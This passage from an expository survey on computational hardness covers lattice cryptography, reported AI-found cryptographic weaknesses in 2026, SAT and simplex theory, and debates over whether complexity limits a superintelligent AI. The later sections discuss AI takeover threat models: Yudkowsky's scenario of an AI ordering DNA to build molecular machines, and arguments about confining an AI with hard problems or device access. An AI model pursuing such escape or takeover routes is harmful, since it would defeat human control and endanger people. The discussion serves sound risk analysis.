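In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved a more powerful result of this kind about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Given a few arrows that generate the grid, a program has to find a short arrow from one grid point to another. This is easy in two dimensions, but the best known methods take exponential time as the number of dimensions grows. Ajtai showed how to generate random instances of a related problem such that any program that solves a reasonable share of them could be used to find nearly shortest arrows in *every* lattice. So if finding these arrows is hard in some lattices, almost all of the random instances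 are hard too.

In 2005 Oded Regev connected lattices to a problem that is convenient for encryption, called *learning with errors* (LWE). In a tiny version, the owner of a key chooses the secret numbers $s_1 = 10$ and $s_2 = 7$, then publishes equations modulo 97 whose right-hand sides are off by 1:

$$3s_1 + 20s_2 \approx 74, \qquad 45s_1 + 8s_2 \approx 20, \qquad 12s_1 + 50s_2 \approx 83.$$

A sender adds up a random selection of these equations. Adding the first and third gives $15s_1 + 70s_2 \approx 60$. To send a 0, the sender transmits this equation unchanged. To send a 1, the sender first adds 48, about half of 97, to the right-hand side, which becomes 11 modulo 97. The owner knows that the left-hand side is 640, or 58 modulo 97, and subtracts 58 from the right-hand side. A 0 leaves 2, which is close to zero, and a 1 leaves 50, which is close to 48.

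Without the errors, an eavesdropper could find the secret numbers by Gaussian elimination, the same method that solves random XOR formulas. But every time elimination combines two equations, it also combines their errors. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors soon become too large for the equations to reveal the secret numbers. Regev proved that any program that solves random LWE instances could be turned into a quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest arrows in every lattice.

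Neither proof shows that breaking lattice encryption is as hard as solving an NP-hard problem. Finding the very shortest arrow is NP-hard, but Ajtai and Regev started from versions where an arrow several times longer is acceptable, by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions. When arrows that long are allowed, "yes" and "no" answers to the corresponding yes-or-no question both have short proofs, as they do for factoring. The reductions also lose too much efficiency to determine safe key sizes, so designers rely on estimates of how much computation the best known attacks need.

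### Structured lattices

Plain LWE needs large keys, so designers shrink them by using equations whose coefficients repeat in a pattern. This gives the corresponding lattices extra algebraic structure. The US standards agency NIST chose *module lattices*, which have this structure, for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of its main *post-quantum* standards. Such standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could factor large numbers in polynomial time if they were big enough. For module lattices, however, the worst-case guarantee covers only lattices with the same structure.

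On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that AI discovered for some of these structured problems. Its running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial. Proofs like Regev's remain valid. Random structured instances are still as hard as the worst ones, but the worst ones are easier for quantum computers than researchers had believed.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, examined the result before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The faster growth rate also applies as each structured component gets bigger, but NIST's standards fix that size at 256 and gain security by using more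 components. As with the new 3-SAT algorithm, an important theorem about large $n$ has no direct effect at the sizes people use. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure. He says he never got a fully satisfying answer. CIRG still recommends moving to the current standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer operations than the new attack needs.

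### The December disclosures

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the two companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

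Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. British officials also saw no immediate threat, according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key systems. If Prince is right, the trillion GPU-years in the table may overstate the security of 2,048-bit keys, because that figure assumes a published method.

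The National Security Agency (NSA) had already, on December 2, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to its advisory, which Tsai reproduces in part, the move is urgent because adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have the means. A message that must stay secret for 20 years needs a cipher that will last that long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

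Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the complexity theory of cryptography, doesn't think cryptography's foundations are failing. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's reputation. Her argument about other countries doesn't depend on that interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite the argument in their statement.

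Aaronson is less confident about the systems in use, and writes in *Every call* (2026) that it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unharmed. He expressed this view before the December announcements and said he had no specific information about a dangerous break.

### Discoveries, assumptions and programming errors

Factoring is hard as far as anyone knows, but the evidence is a record of failed attempts, and one discovery can overturn it. A discovery overturned similar evidence for HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that its designers withdrew it after Claude found a weakness in 2026. Factoring has a much longer record, but it mostly reflects human effort, so it is weaker evidence about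 what AI systems will find. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which cryptographic systems their models failed to break and how hard they tried, which would make failed attacks more informative.

A clever algorithm may refute the assumption behind a proof, but the proof itself remains correct. Regev's theorem still holds, so LWE is hard as long as lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The exponential time hypothesis is one assumption that failed, and CIRG mentions that OpenAI's refutation of it has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers.

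CIRG recommends that designers prepare for such surprises with *hybrids*, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all, and with software that lets engineers replace a broken system quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this flexibility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

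Many real failures come from how the algorithms are implemented, not from the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests that found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. Programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. An attacker who finds such a mistake may not need to solve the hard problem, and a hybrid can fail the same way if both its ciphers rely on the same faulty code.

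## What the solved cases share and where they differ

Several features might explain why some hard problems give way and others don't. The table compares the cases on each of them.

| Case | Where instances come from | Sense of "solved" | Cheap verifier? | Prior data or practice | Does an opponent pick the instance? | Where difficulty returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial formulas | Circuits, programs, plans | Solution, or proof that none exists | Yes | Decades of shared solver code | No | Counting arguments, some circuits |
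| Random formulas | Chance | Unsolved near the threshold beyond modest sizes | For solutions | Of little use | No | Near the threshold |
| Tours | Maps | Proved optimal, or within a tiny gap | Yes, with stored bounds | Cutting planes since 1954 | No | Time windows, several vehicles |
| Job shops | Factories, benchmark generators | Proved optimal, or within a known gap | For schedules, rarely for bounds | Decades of solver work | No | Similar numbers of jobs and machines |
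| Go and chess | Positions reached in play | Better than people | Only in solved endgames | Millions of self-play games | Yes, through moves | Positions that self-play neglects |
| Single proteins | Evolution | Accurate on the usual inputs | No, only laboratory work | About 170,000 structures | No | Mutations, changing shapes |
| Mathematical proofs | Mathematicians' questions | Proved, for a minority of open problems | Yes, for formal proofs | The mathematical literature | No | Most open problems |
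| Factoring, lattices | Cipher designers | Publicly unsolved at recommended sizes | Yes | Decades of attacks | Yes, deliberately | At recommended sizes |

No single property separates the successes from the failures. Factoring large numbers remains hard even though a computer can check the factors of a number as easily as a solution to an industrial formula. Many job-shop scheduling problems also remain unsolved, even though no adversary designed them.

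### A parameter that stays small

An NP-hard problem can be easy when some feature of the instance other than its size stays small. In Vertex Cover, for example, a program must decide whether $k$ nodes are enough to touch every link of a network. It can pick any link that its chosen nodes don't yet touch. At least one end of that link must belong to the cover, so the program tries each in turn. It makes at most $k$ such choices in a row, so there are at most $2^k$ branches, however large the network.

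A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k) \cdot n^{O(1)},$$

where $n$ is the size of the instance and $f$ depends only on the parameter $k$. For Vertex Cover, Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022), in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*, reduced $f(k)$ to $1.25284^k$. At $k = 50$ that is about 78,000, whereas there are about $3 \times 10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 nodes from 10,000.

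A theorem of this kind explains practical success only if the parameter is small in real instances. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, treats checking this as a separate step, which researchers can do by measuring benchmarks or modelling where instances come from.

For SAT solvers, most proposed parameters fail at that step. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a solver to check whether each of 766 hardware designs could first fail at step 1, step 2 and so on up to step 100. Judging by fitted curves rather than proofs, solving time grew linearly with formula length for 333 designs, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148. The other 17 gave too little data to classify.

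Each formula is a chain of similar links, so its treewidth stays small. An algorithm based on treewidth would scale linearly on every design. The CDCL solver scaled linearly on some designs and exponentially on others, so low treewidth can't be the reason for its success. The clause-to-variable ratio and the modularity were also much the same in both groups.

Proofdoors, which break a refutation into chunks connected by short summaries, did better. On designs with linear growth, the summaries usually stayed small, and the solver learned clauses that served the same purpose as each summary in turn. Using one method of computing summaries, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in 102 of 133 linear cases and 7 of 18 exponential ones. The computation timed out on another 109 linear and 53 exponential cases, so measuring the parameter is often harder than solving the formula.

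They also shuffled the clauses of the easy formulas and the entries within them. This doesn't change the underlying question, but the solver took more than eight times as long on average. So industrial formulas seem to be easy partly because of the order in which the encoding program writes them, which influences the solver's guesses.

Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that real formulas have helpful structure because they are compressible, meaning that a short program can generate them from a design with many repeated parts. An airline's scheduling formula, for instance, repeats the same rules many times because the airline has few types of aircraft but many routes. Formulas that encode the factoring of large random products also fit this idea, since they are hard and don't compress well. But compressibility isn't enough to make a formula easy, because pigeonhole formulas have very short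 descriptions and are still hard for resolution. Hemaspaandra and Williams think a full explanation might have to include how people design complex systems. They add that if all the software we can verify has such simple structure, we may be missing more efficient designs.

### Noise and the simplex method

Another explanation is that bad instances are so fragile that a small random change makes them easy to solve. The main example is the *simplex method*, introduced by George Dantzig in 1947, which solves linear programs, including those inside branch-and-cut solvers. The permitted solutions of a linear program form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the objective until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

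In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it can also take exponentially many steps. Their example is a slightly squashed cube. In three dimensions, one version asks for the largest $x_3$ subject to

$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad \tfrac{x_1}{4} \le x_2 \le 1 - \tfrac{x_1}{4}, \qquad \tfrac{x_2}{4} \le x_3 \le 1 - \tfrac{x_2}{4}.$$

A single edge leads from the corner (0, 0, 0) to the best corner, (0, 0, 1). But if the method tries the directions in a fixed order and takes the first that increases $x_3$, it visits all eight corners, at heights 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. With 50 variables, the same construction has $2^{50}$ corners, about a quadrillion.

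Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, introduced a measure between the worst case and the average case. An adversary picks any instance $x$, and random noise then changes every number in it slightly. The *smoothed complexity* is the expected running time for the adversary's best choice:

$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\, T(x + \sigma \lVert x \rVert g) \,\big],$$

where $T$ is the running time, $g$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. With $\sigma = 0$ this is the worst case, and with a very large $\sigma$ it is the average over random instances. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed complexity polynomial in the size of the instance and $1/\sigma$.

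The first bound was far too large to predict actual running times. For $d$ variables and $n$ constraints it grew like $\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86}$, according to Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. With 100 variables and 200 constraints, $d^{55} n^{86}$ is about $10^{308}$, while a problem of that size has fewer than $10^{59}$ corners to visit. Bach and Huiberts reduced the leading term to

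$$\sigma^{-1/2}\, d^{11/4} (\log n)^{7/4}$$

and proved that no simplex method can depend much less on $\sigma$.

Both nevertheless doubt that smoothed analysis explains practice, for reasons given in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025). In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, but Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero coefficients, the long path around the Klee–Minty cube remains. Real coefficients may also be too closely related to tolerate independent noise. In one benchmark constraint, random changes of 0.1% made the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average.

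Bach and colleagues studied the code and manuals of real solvers before choosing their assumptions. They found that major solvers add small random amounts to the problem's limits or objective, within the error that users already accept. For a simplified solver of this kind, they proved a polynomial bound that depends on quantities they could measure on benchmarks. The useful noise may therefore come from the software rather than the data.

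Linear programming is not NP-hard, since other algorithms solve it in polynomial time. These theorems help explain why each step inside a tour or scheduling solver is fast, but not why the solver needs so few branches. They explain even less about formulas and proofs, where a small change can turn a true statement into a false one.

### Preparation stored in advance

A program can also do most of its work before it receives the instance. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied a model of this in 1980. For each input length, the program receives an *advice string*, which can be any text of polynomial length. The same advice serves every instance of that length, and the time to produce it doesn't count. *P/poly* is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with this advice.

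The weights of a trained network are a kind of advice, because training, the slow part, happens only once. A chess endgame tablebase is a purer example, since its builders do all the searching in advance.

According to the lecture slides *Circuit complexity*, Karp and Lipton considered whether SAT might be tractable in this sense, with a short, fast program for each input length, even if P ≠ NP. Such programs would put all of NP inside the class P/poly. The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of increasingly large classes that starts with P and NP, and Karp and Lipton showed that it would collapse to its second level if P/poly contained NP, as a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2006) explains. Few theorists expect that collapse, so preparation probably can't make every instance of an NP-hard problem easy, but it can help with the usual ones.

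Training data are a restricted form of advice because they consist of solved examples. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) uses an artificial problem to show that they can still be powerful. For each input length, a hidden bit determines whether to reverse an answer that is otherwise easy to compute. The bit is hard to compute, but one solved example reveals it and makes every other instance of that length easy. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves that examples are nonetheless strictly weaker than unrestricted advice.

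Stored preparation fits Go, chess and protein structure best. It is also consistent with those programs' failures on Go positions that self-play rarely produces and on RNA, for which few structures are known. In proof search, the mathematical literature plays a similar role. By contrast, solving one random formula reveals almost nothing about the next, and cipher designers try to ensure that finding one key reveals almost nothing about another.

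### Accepting a good answer

Programs can also succeed because users accept answers that are less than optimal. This explains much of the success with job shops, very large tours and Go, but not with industrial formulas or the record tours, which solvers settled exactly. Approximation also doesn't help when only an exact answer is useful, as in breaking RSA, where a number that almost divides the key is useless.

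In other cases, the hard instances may be ones that nobody needs to solve. Roughgarden discusses this possibility for clustering, the task of sorting data points into coherent groups. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard for almost every natural way of scoring it, yet simple programs regularly find sensible groups in real data. The hard instances may be data sets with no meaningful groups to find.

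Theorists make this precise with *perturbation stability*. An instance is stable if its best solution remains the best after small changes to the numbers in the input. Many NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms for sufficiently stable instances. Natural proteins may be easy for a related reason, since evolution favoured chains whose native structure has clearly lower free energy than the alternatives. An RSA key is at the other extreme, because changing its last digit gives a number with entirely different prime factors.

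### The problems that people reformulate or drop

Some of the apparent success comes from which problems people count. Engineers often change a problem until a solver can handle it, as Kun's team at Google did when it split its data-centre model into parts (Halfspace). Suppose engineers try 1,000 problems. The solver handles 400 as they stand and another 300 after the engineers simplify them, and the engineers abandon the rest. If they publish only the successes, they report 700 problems, all solved, although the solver handled 40% of the original ones.

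*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) describes how benchmarks strengthen this bias. Test problems usually first appear in papers about new algorithms, and those papers are unlikely to be published unless the algorithm solves most of the problems. Problems that suit existing methods therefore become the standard tests. A later algorithm with different strengths does badly on them, and its inventor may never publish it. Kerschke, Auger and colleagues report that researchers in computational heuristics also cherry-pick time limits and rival algorithms. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since the SAT Competition leaves out many formulas that are easy for solvers.

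Better records would correct for much of this. Companies could publish samples of everything they give to a solver, including runs that timed out and the original versions of problems they simplified. Laboratories could always state how many problems a model attempted. Blind tests such as CASP also make it harder to select only the successes afterwards.

Researchers can also enlarge instances until the solver fails. Zhang and colleagues did this, and solving time grew exponentially for about one design in five. Their designs came from a competition collection, so the share in ordinary industrial work may differ. Hooker recommended controlled experiments on artificial instances that differ in one feature at a time. These can show why an algorithm works, but not how often easy instances occur in practice.

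### Could theory have predicted the successes?

Fixed-parameter theorems can predict success when the parameter is known in advance. An engineer who needs a cover of at most 50 nodes knows before starting that the search will be manageable. Most of the other explanations came after the successes. Spielman and Teng published their explanation of the simplex method's speed more than half a century after Dantzig introduced the method. Bach and colleagues warn against choosing parameters because they make a bound easy to prove, then looking for reasons why they should be small. They chose their own assumptions first, but they too were explaining a method already known to be fast.

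The proofdoor theory has passed a somewhat harder test. Singh and colleagues published it in March 2026, and the measurements in the study of hardware designs, which appeared in May, mostly agreed with it. But SAT solvers had already been succeeding for decades, and nobody has an efficient way to find a proofdoor before solving the formula.

If the idea of stored preparation is right, programs should get better at predicting RNA structures as laboratories measure more of them, which researchers can still check. The idea doesn't specify how many examples are enough, so no one could have used it to predict when protein structure prediction would succeed.

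For tours, users can judge the difficulty before branching starts by looking at the gap between the relaxation and the best known tour. A tiny gap usually means that the solver can finish the proof of optimality. Users of other solvers can run small instances from the same family and watch how the solving time grows, but this can mislead them. For one hardware design in the study by Zhang and colleagues, solving time grew linearly when the number of steps was even and exponentially when it was odd, so someone who tested only even numbers would have missed the difficulty.

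## The argument that complexity limits a capable planner

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that very intelligent machines would achieve little more than people do. If most important problems get much harder as they grow, then even a far more intelligent planner could solve only slightly larger ones. People on both sides of the debate about AI risk have taken this argument seriously because, if it is right, there is a limit to how powerful an AI could become.

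### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

The novelist Ramez Naam made the argument in two guest posts on the writer Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014. He was responding to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Naam objected that the difficulty of most real problems grows faster than linearly. He wrote that computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry was still hard. Even its fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. He listed some important kinds of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems, and thought that designing a mind might be one too.

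A simple model shows how this would stop an explosion. Suppose a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, and designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes effort proportional to $N^2$. If the effort a designer can supply is proportional to its own intelligence, each generation determines the next:

$$N_{k+1} = 2\sqrt{N_k}.$$

The first AI has intelligence 2, and its successors have 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67. Later ones approach 4 but never reach it. If difficulty grew linearly, the successors would have 4, 8 and 16. A reader of Naam's blog tried several growth rates for difficulty in a spreadsheet, and intelligence levelled off at almost every rate faster than linear.

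Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the most detailed reply, objects that this argument assumes a fixed amount of computing. In the model above, multiplying the computing budget by ten raises the limit from 4 to 40. Gwern also points out that an intelligence explosion only has to end well above human level to matter, and a limit of 4 is already four times the intelligence of the whole team. Hertling's *The Singularity Is Still Closer than It Appears* (2014) gives a milder rebuttal, comparing the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations from a chain of poorly known probabilities.

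Chess seems to provide evidence for diminishing returns. Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, described how the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad cites similar findings for Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that the intelligence of computers increased by the same factor.

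However, the straight line for chess is partly a product of the Elo scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, nobody can say whether the returns to intelligence are diminishing in a sense that matters.

### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern fills in the missing steps of Naam's argument:

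1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or in other difficult classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger instances earns only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have little long-term effect.
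7. If each AI has little effect, all of them together have little effect.
8. The arrival of intelligent AIs would therefore change little.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

The first two steps overlook that the hardness theorems concern exact answers to every instance. A method can be slow on some instances but fast on most. For example, the popular sorting method Quicksort usually needs about 20 million steps for a million items but can need a trillion on an unlucky ordering. Programmers use it anyway, unless an attacker could choose the ordering. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for weak vision. Gwern also lists randomised algorithms as a way around the theorems, but these probably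 help less, since most theorists believe that randomness never turns an exponential problem into a polynomial one.

Against the claim that the best agent gains only slightly larger instances, Gwern argues that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth rate while one runs thousands of times faster or has far more computers. How much this helps depends on the growth rate:

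| Steps needed for size $n$ | Largest instance in $10^{15}$ steps | Largest instance with a million times more steps |
|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 32 million | 32 billion |
| $1.25^n$ | 155 | 217 |
| $2^n$ | 50 | 70 |

Naam is right that enormous resources bring only a small gain on a problem that really takes $2^n$ steps. A method that takes $1.25^n$ steps would help much more than a million times the computing power. A more intelligent planner would therefore gain most from better algorithms, or from noticing that its instances are easy.

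Small improvements can still have large effects. A delivery firm with revenue of \$100 million and costs of \$97 million would raise its profit by almost a third if better routes cut its costs by 1%. Gwern also compares human brains with those of cats. People have about 113 times as many neurons, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet.

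Advantages also accumulate. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which corresponds to an expected score of about 94% per game. If there were no draws, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a planner that makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step could do much better over a long plan.

Gwern disputes the claim that many AIs together would have little effect. People can copy software, he argues, so a program no more capable than one person could still change the world if billions of copies were running.

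### Better imperfect heuristics

In a remark quoted by Gwern, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers, so it doesn't show which would win a contest. To defeat people, he writes, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

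Go supports the first part of this, since KataGo beats the best professionals in ordinary games despite the weaknesses its attackers exploited. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former technology chief, argued that mathematicians will never run out of work because some problems will always be hard for computers. Gwern noted that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, are computationally hard too. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the argument further, because AI systems settled hundreds of open questions without a general method for finding proofs.

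Aaronson's point is about relative ability, so it doesn't imply that a machine could do everything people imagine. If a task is too hard for any heuristic, a superior planner will fail at it too.

### What hardness still rules out

A complexity researcher who debated Gwern online accepted the standard caveats about worst cases and constant factors, but replied that many problems are hard in practice and that theory gives good reasons why. For example, the researcher thought even a galaxy-sized quantum computer might fail to work out who wins from a randomly chosen Go position, although an AI wouldn't need to do this to beat every human player. Designing minds might also be so hard that an AI as intelligent as its builders would need a century to double its ability.

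Chaotic systems such as the weather were another example. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Gwern's answer, an idea attributed to John von Neumann, was to control the processes that one can't predict. That works only if the planner can intervene at the right places, which may require prediction.

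They also disagreed about cryptography. The researcher imagined two people whose devices are joined by a wire and can only edit and encrypt text. To read their messages, an AI would have to break the cipher or get access to a device. Gwern replied that intelligence agencies routinely get access to devices. Both points can be right. A sound cipher forces the attacker to use other routes, which the defenders can guard, but it doesn't make the messages safe.

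In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, Keith Adams argues that predictions of all-powerful AI rest on "intelligence", a word with no technical definition. "Hardness" has a precise meaning and applies to every possible program, however clever. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, therefore proposes using hard problems to confine an AI, as cryptographers use them to stop codebreakers. Even without such a barrier, Adams expects an AI to run into hard problems everywhere. Adams concludes that extreme measures, such as halting AI research, need a justification at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

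Adams is right that arguments about "superintelligence" often assume unlimited abilities. The same criticism applies to Naam, whose calculation needs a numerical scale for intelligence. But the essay's examples of hard problems are finding the shortest tour, satisfying a formula and packing a bag with the most valuable items. Solvers handle many very large tours and formulas, and a polynomial-time method can pack the bag to within any chosen percentage of the best value. Natural problems like these therefore wouldn't reliably confine an AI.

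Cryptography is a better model because designers choose the problem instances. Even there, Adams overstates what the theory guarantees by calling it the reason few serious people expect AI to defeat encryption. Public-key encryption needs stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, and the December disclosures cast doubt on some of those assumptions. Adams also admits having no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety.

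*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite position, that complexity theory doesn't "say anything practical" about the limits of AI or people. It argues that the theorems concern general methods for ever larger instances, while a planner faces particular instances and may exploit a regularity, accept an approximation or avoid the problem. This is a good reply to the claim that a plan must fail because one of its steps is NP-hard, but it doesn't show that the theory has no practical implications. Haken's theorem, for example, implies that plain CDCL solvers will fail on large pigeonhole formulas, and they do. The author also expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect people from one that could attack them physically.

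### Protein folding as a test of forecasting

Like Naam, Yudkowsky (2006) used proteins as an example. In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he imagined an AI that solves the folding problem well enough to design proteins for chosen tasks. The AI orders the matching DNA from laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build increasingly advanced molecular machines. He guessed that the first steps might take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem.

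This scenario was about a very advanced AI and was not a dated forecast. Yudkowsky has since said that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He himself considered predicting folds the least likely step in the scenario, and argued only that an AI could choose special proteins that were easy to predict. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the structures of most natural single proteins, although it was far from a superintelligence. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, declared the problem solved but listed proteins without a fixed shape as a new frontier. Chen and colleagues recall that few people had expected such accurate prediction or thought it possible.

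Yudkowsky was therefore right that AI would solve the problem, but he overestimated how advanced the AI would have to be. Anyone who had predicted from the NP-hardness proofs of the 1990s that the problem would remain unsolved would have been wrong.

Yudkowsky argues that AlphaFold's success was predictable because evolution had repeatedly found proteins that fold reliably, which suggests that their energy landscapes are well behaved. Critics reply that evolution had billions of years and countless organisms to search with, and kept only sequences that fold. In their view, evolution's success shows that a tractable subset exists, but not that folding is easy in general or that a program can learn the subset from a realistic amount of data. They say AlphaFold succeeded because natural proteins belong to a few thousand families of folds and laboratories had already measured many examples.

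The critics are right about the logic, but a forecaster only needed to know about natural proteins, because those were the ones people would ask about. How quickly these proteins fold was also informative. Standard simulations advance by about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) per step, so a protein that folds in one second needs about $10^{15}$ steps. At a microsecond of computing per step, that would take 32 years. This is slow, but it isn't an exponential barrier, so the hardness theorems gave no reason to expect failure on proteins that fold quickly in nature. Success by 2020 depended on data and better networks, so the theorems gave no reason to expect that either.

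This test is limited to a single case, and people discuss that case because the problem was solved. A 2006 prediction that computers would soon factor 2,048-bit numbers would have been wrong so far, at least on the public record. Most of Yudkowsky's scenario is also untested. Predicting a natural protein's shape is much easier than designing a set of proteins that assemble a working machine, so AlphaFold's success is only weak evidence that an AI could design such a set in a week.

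### A theorem about learning from people

The arguments so far apply existing theorems to AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) instead offers a new theorem, presented as proof that building an AI with human-like cognition is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of up to $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method, present or future, to find a program $A$ of limited length. If $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ contains the human-like ones in situation $s$, the program has to satisfy

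$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If two of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 2% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

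The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is random strings, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If one predicts 51% of 40,000 labels correctly, which is four standard deviations above chance, we are almost certainly in the first case. If none beats chance after enough attempts, we are almost certainly in the second. A fast learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

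Van Rooij and colleagues regard the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has better data than any real engineer. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only in careless tests.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof requires a method that can learn from *any* distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, but Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A method could learn human chess moves very well and still fail on the artificial distributions.

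Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that programs can already do. The proof works just as well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs more than a decade ago. It would even "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The mistake is like calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether the formula has only two entries per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

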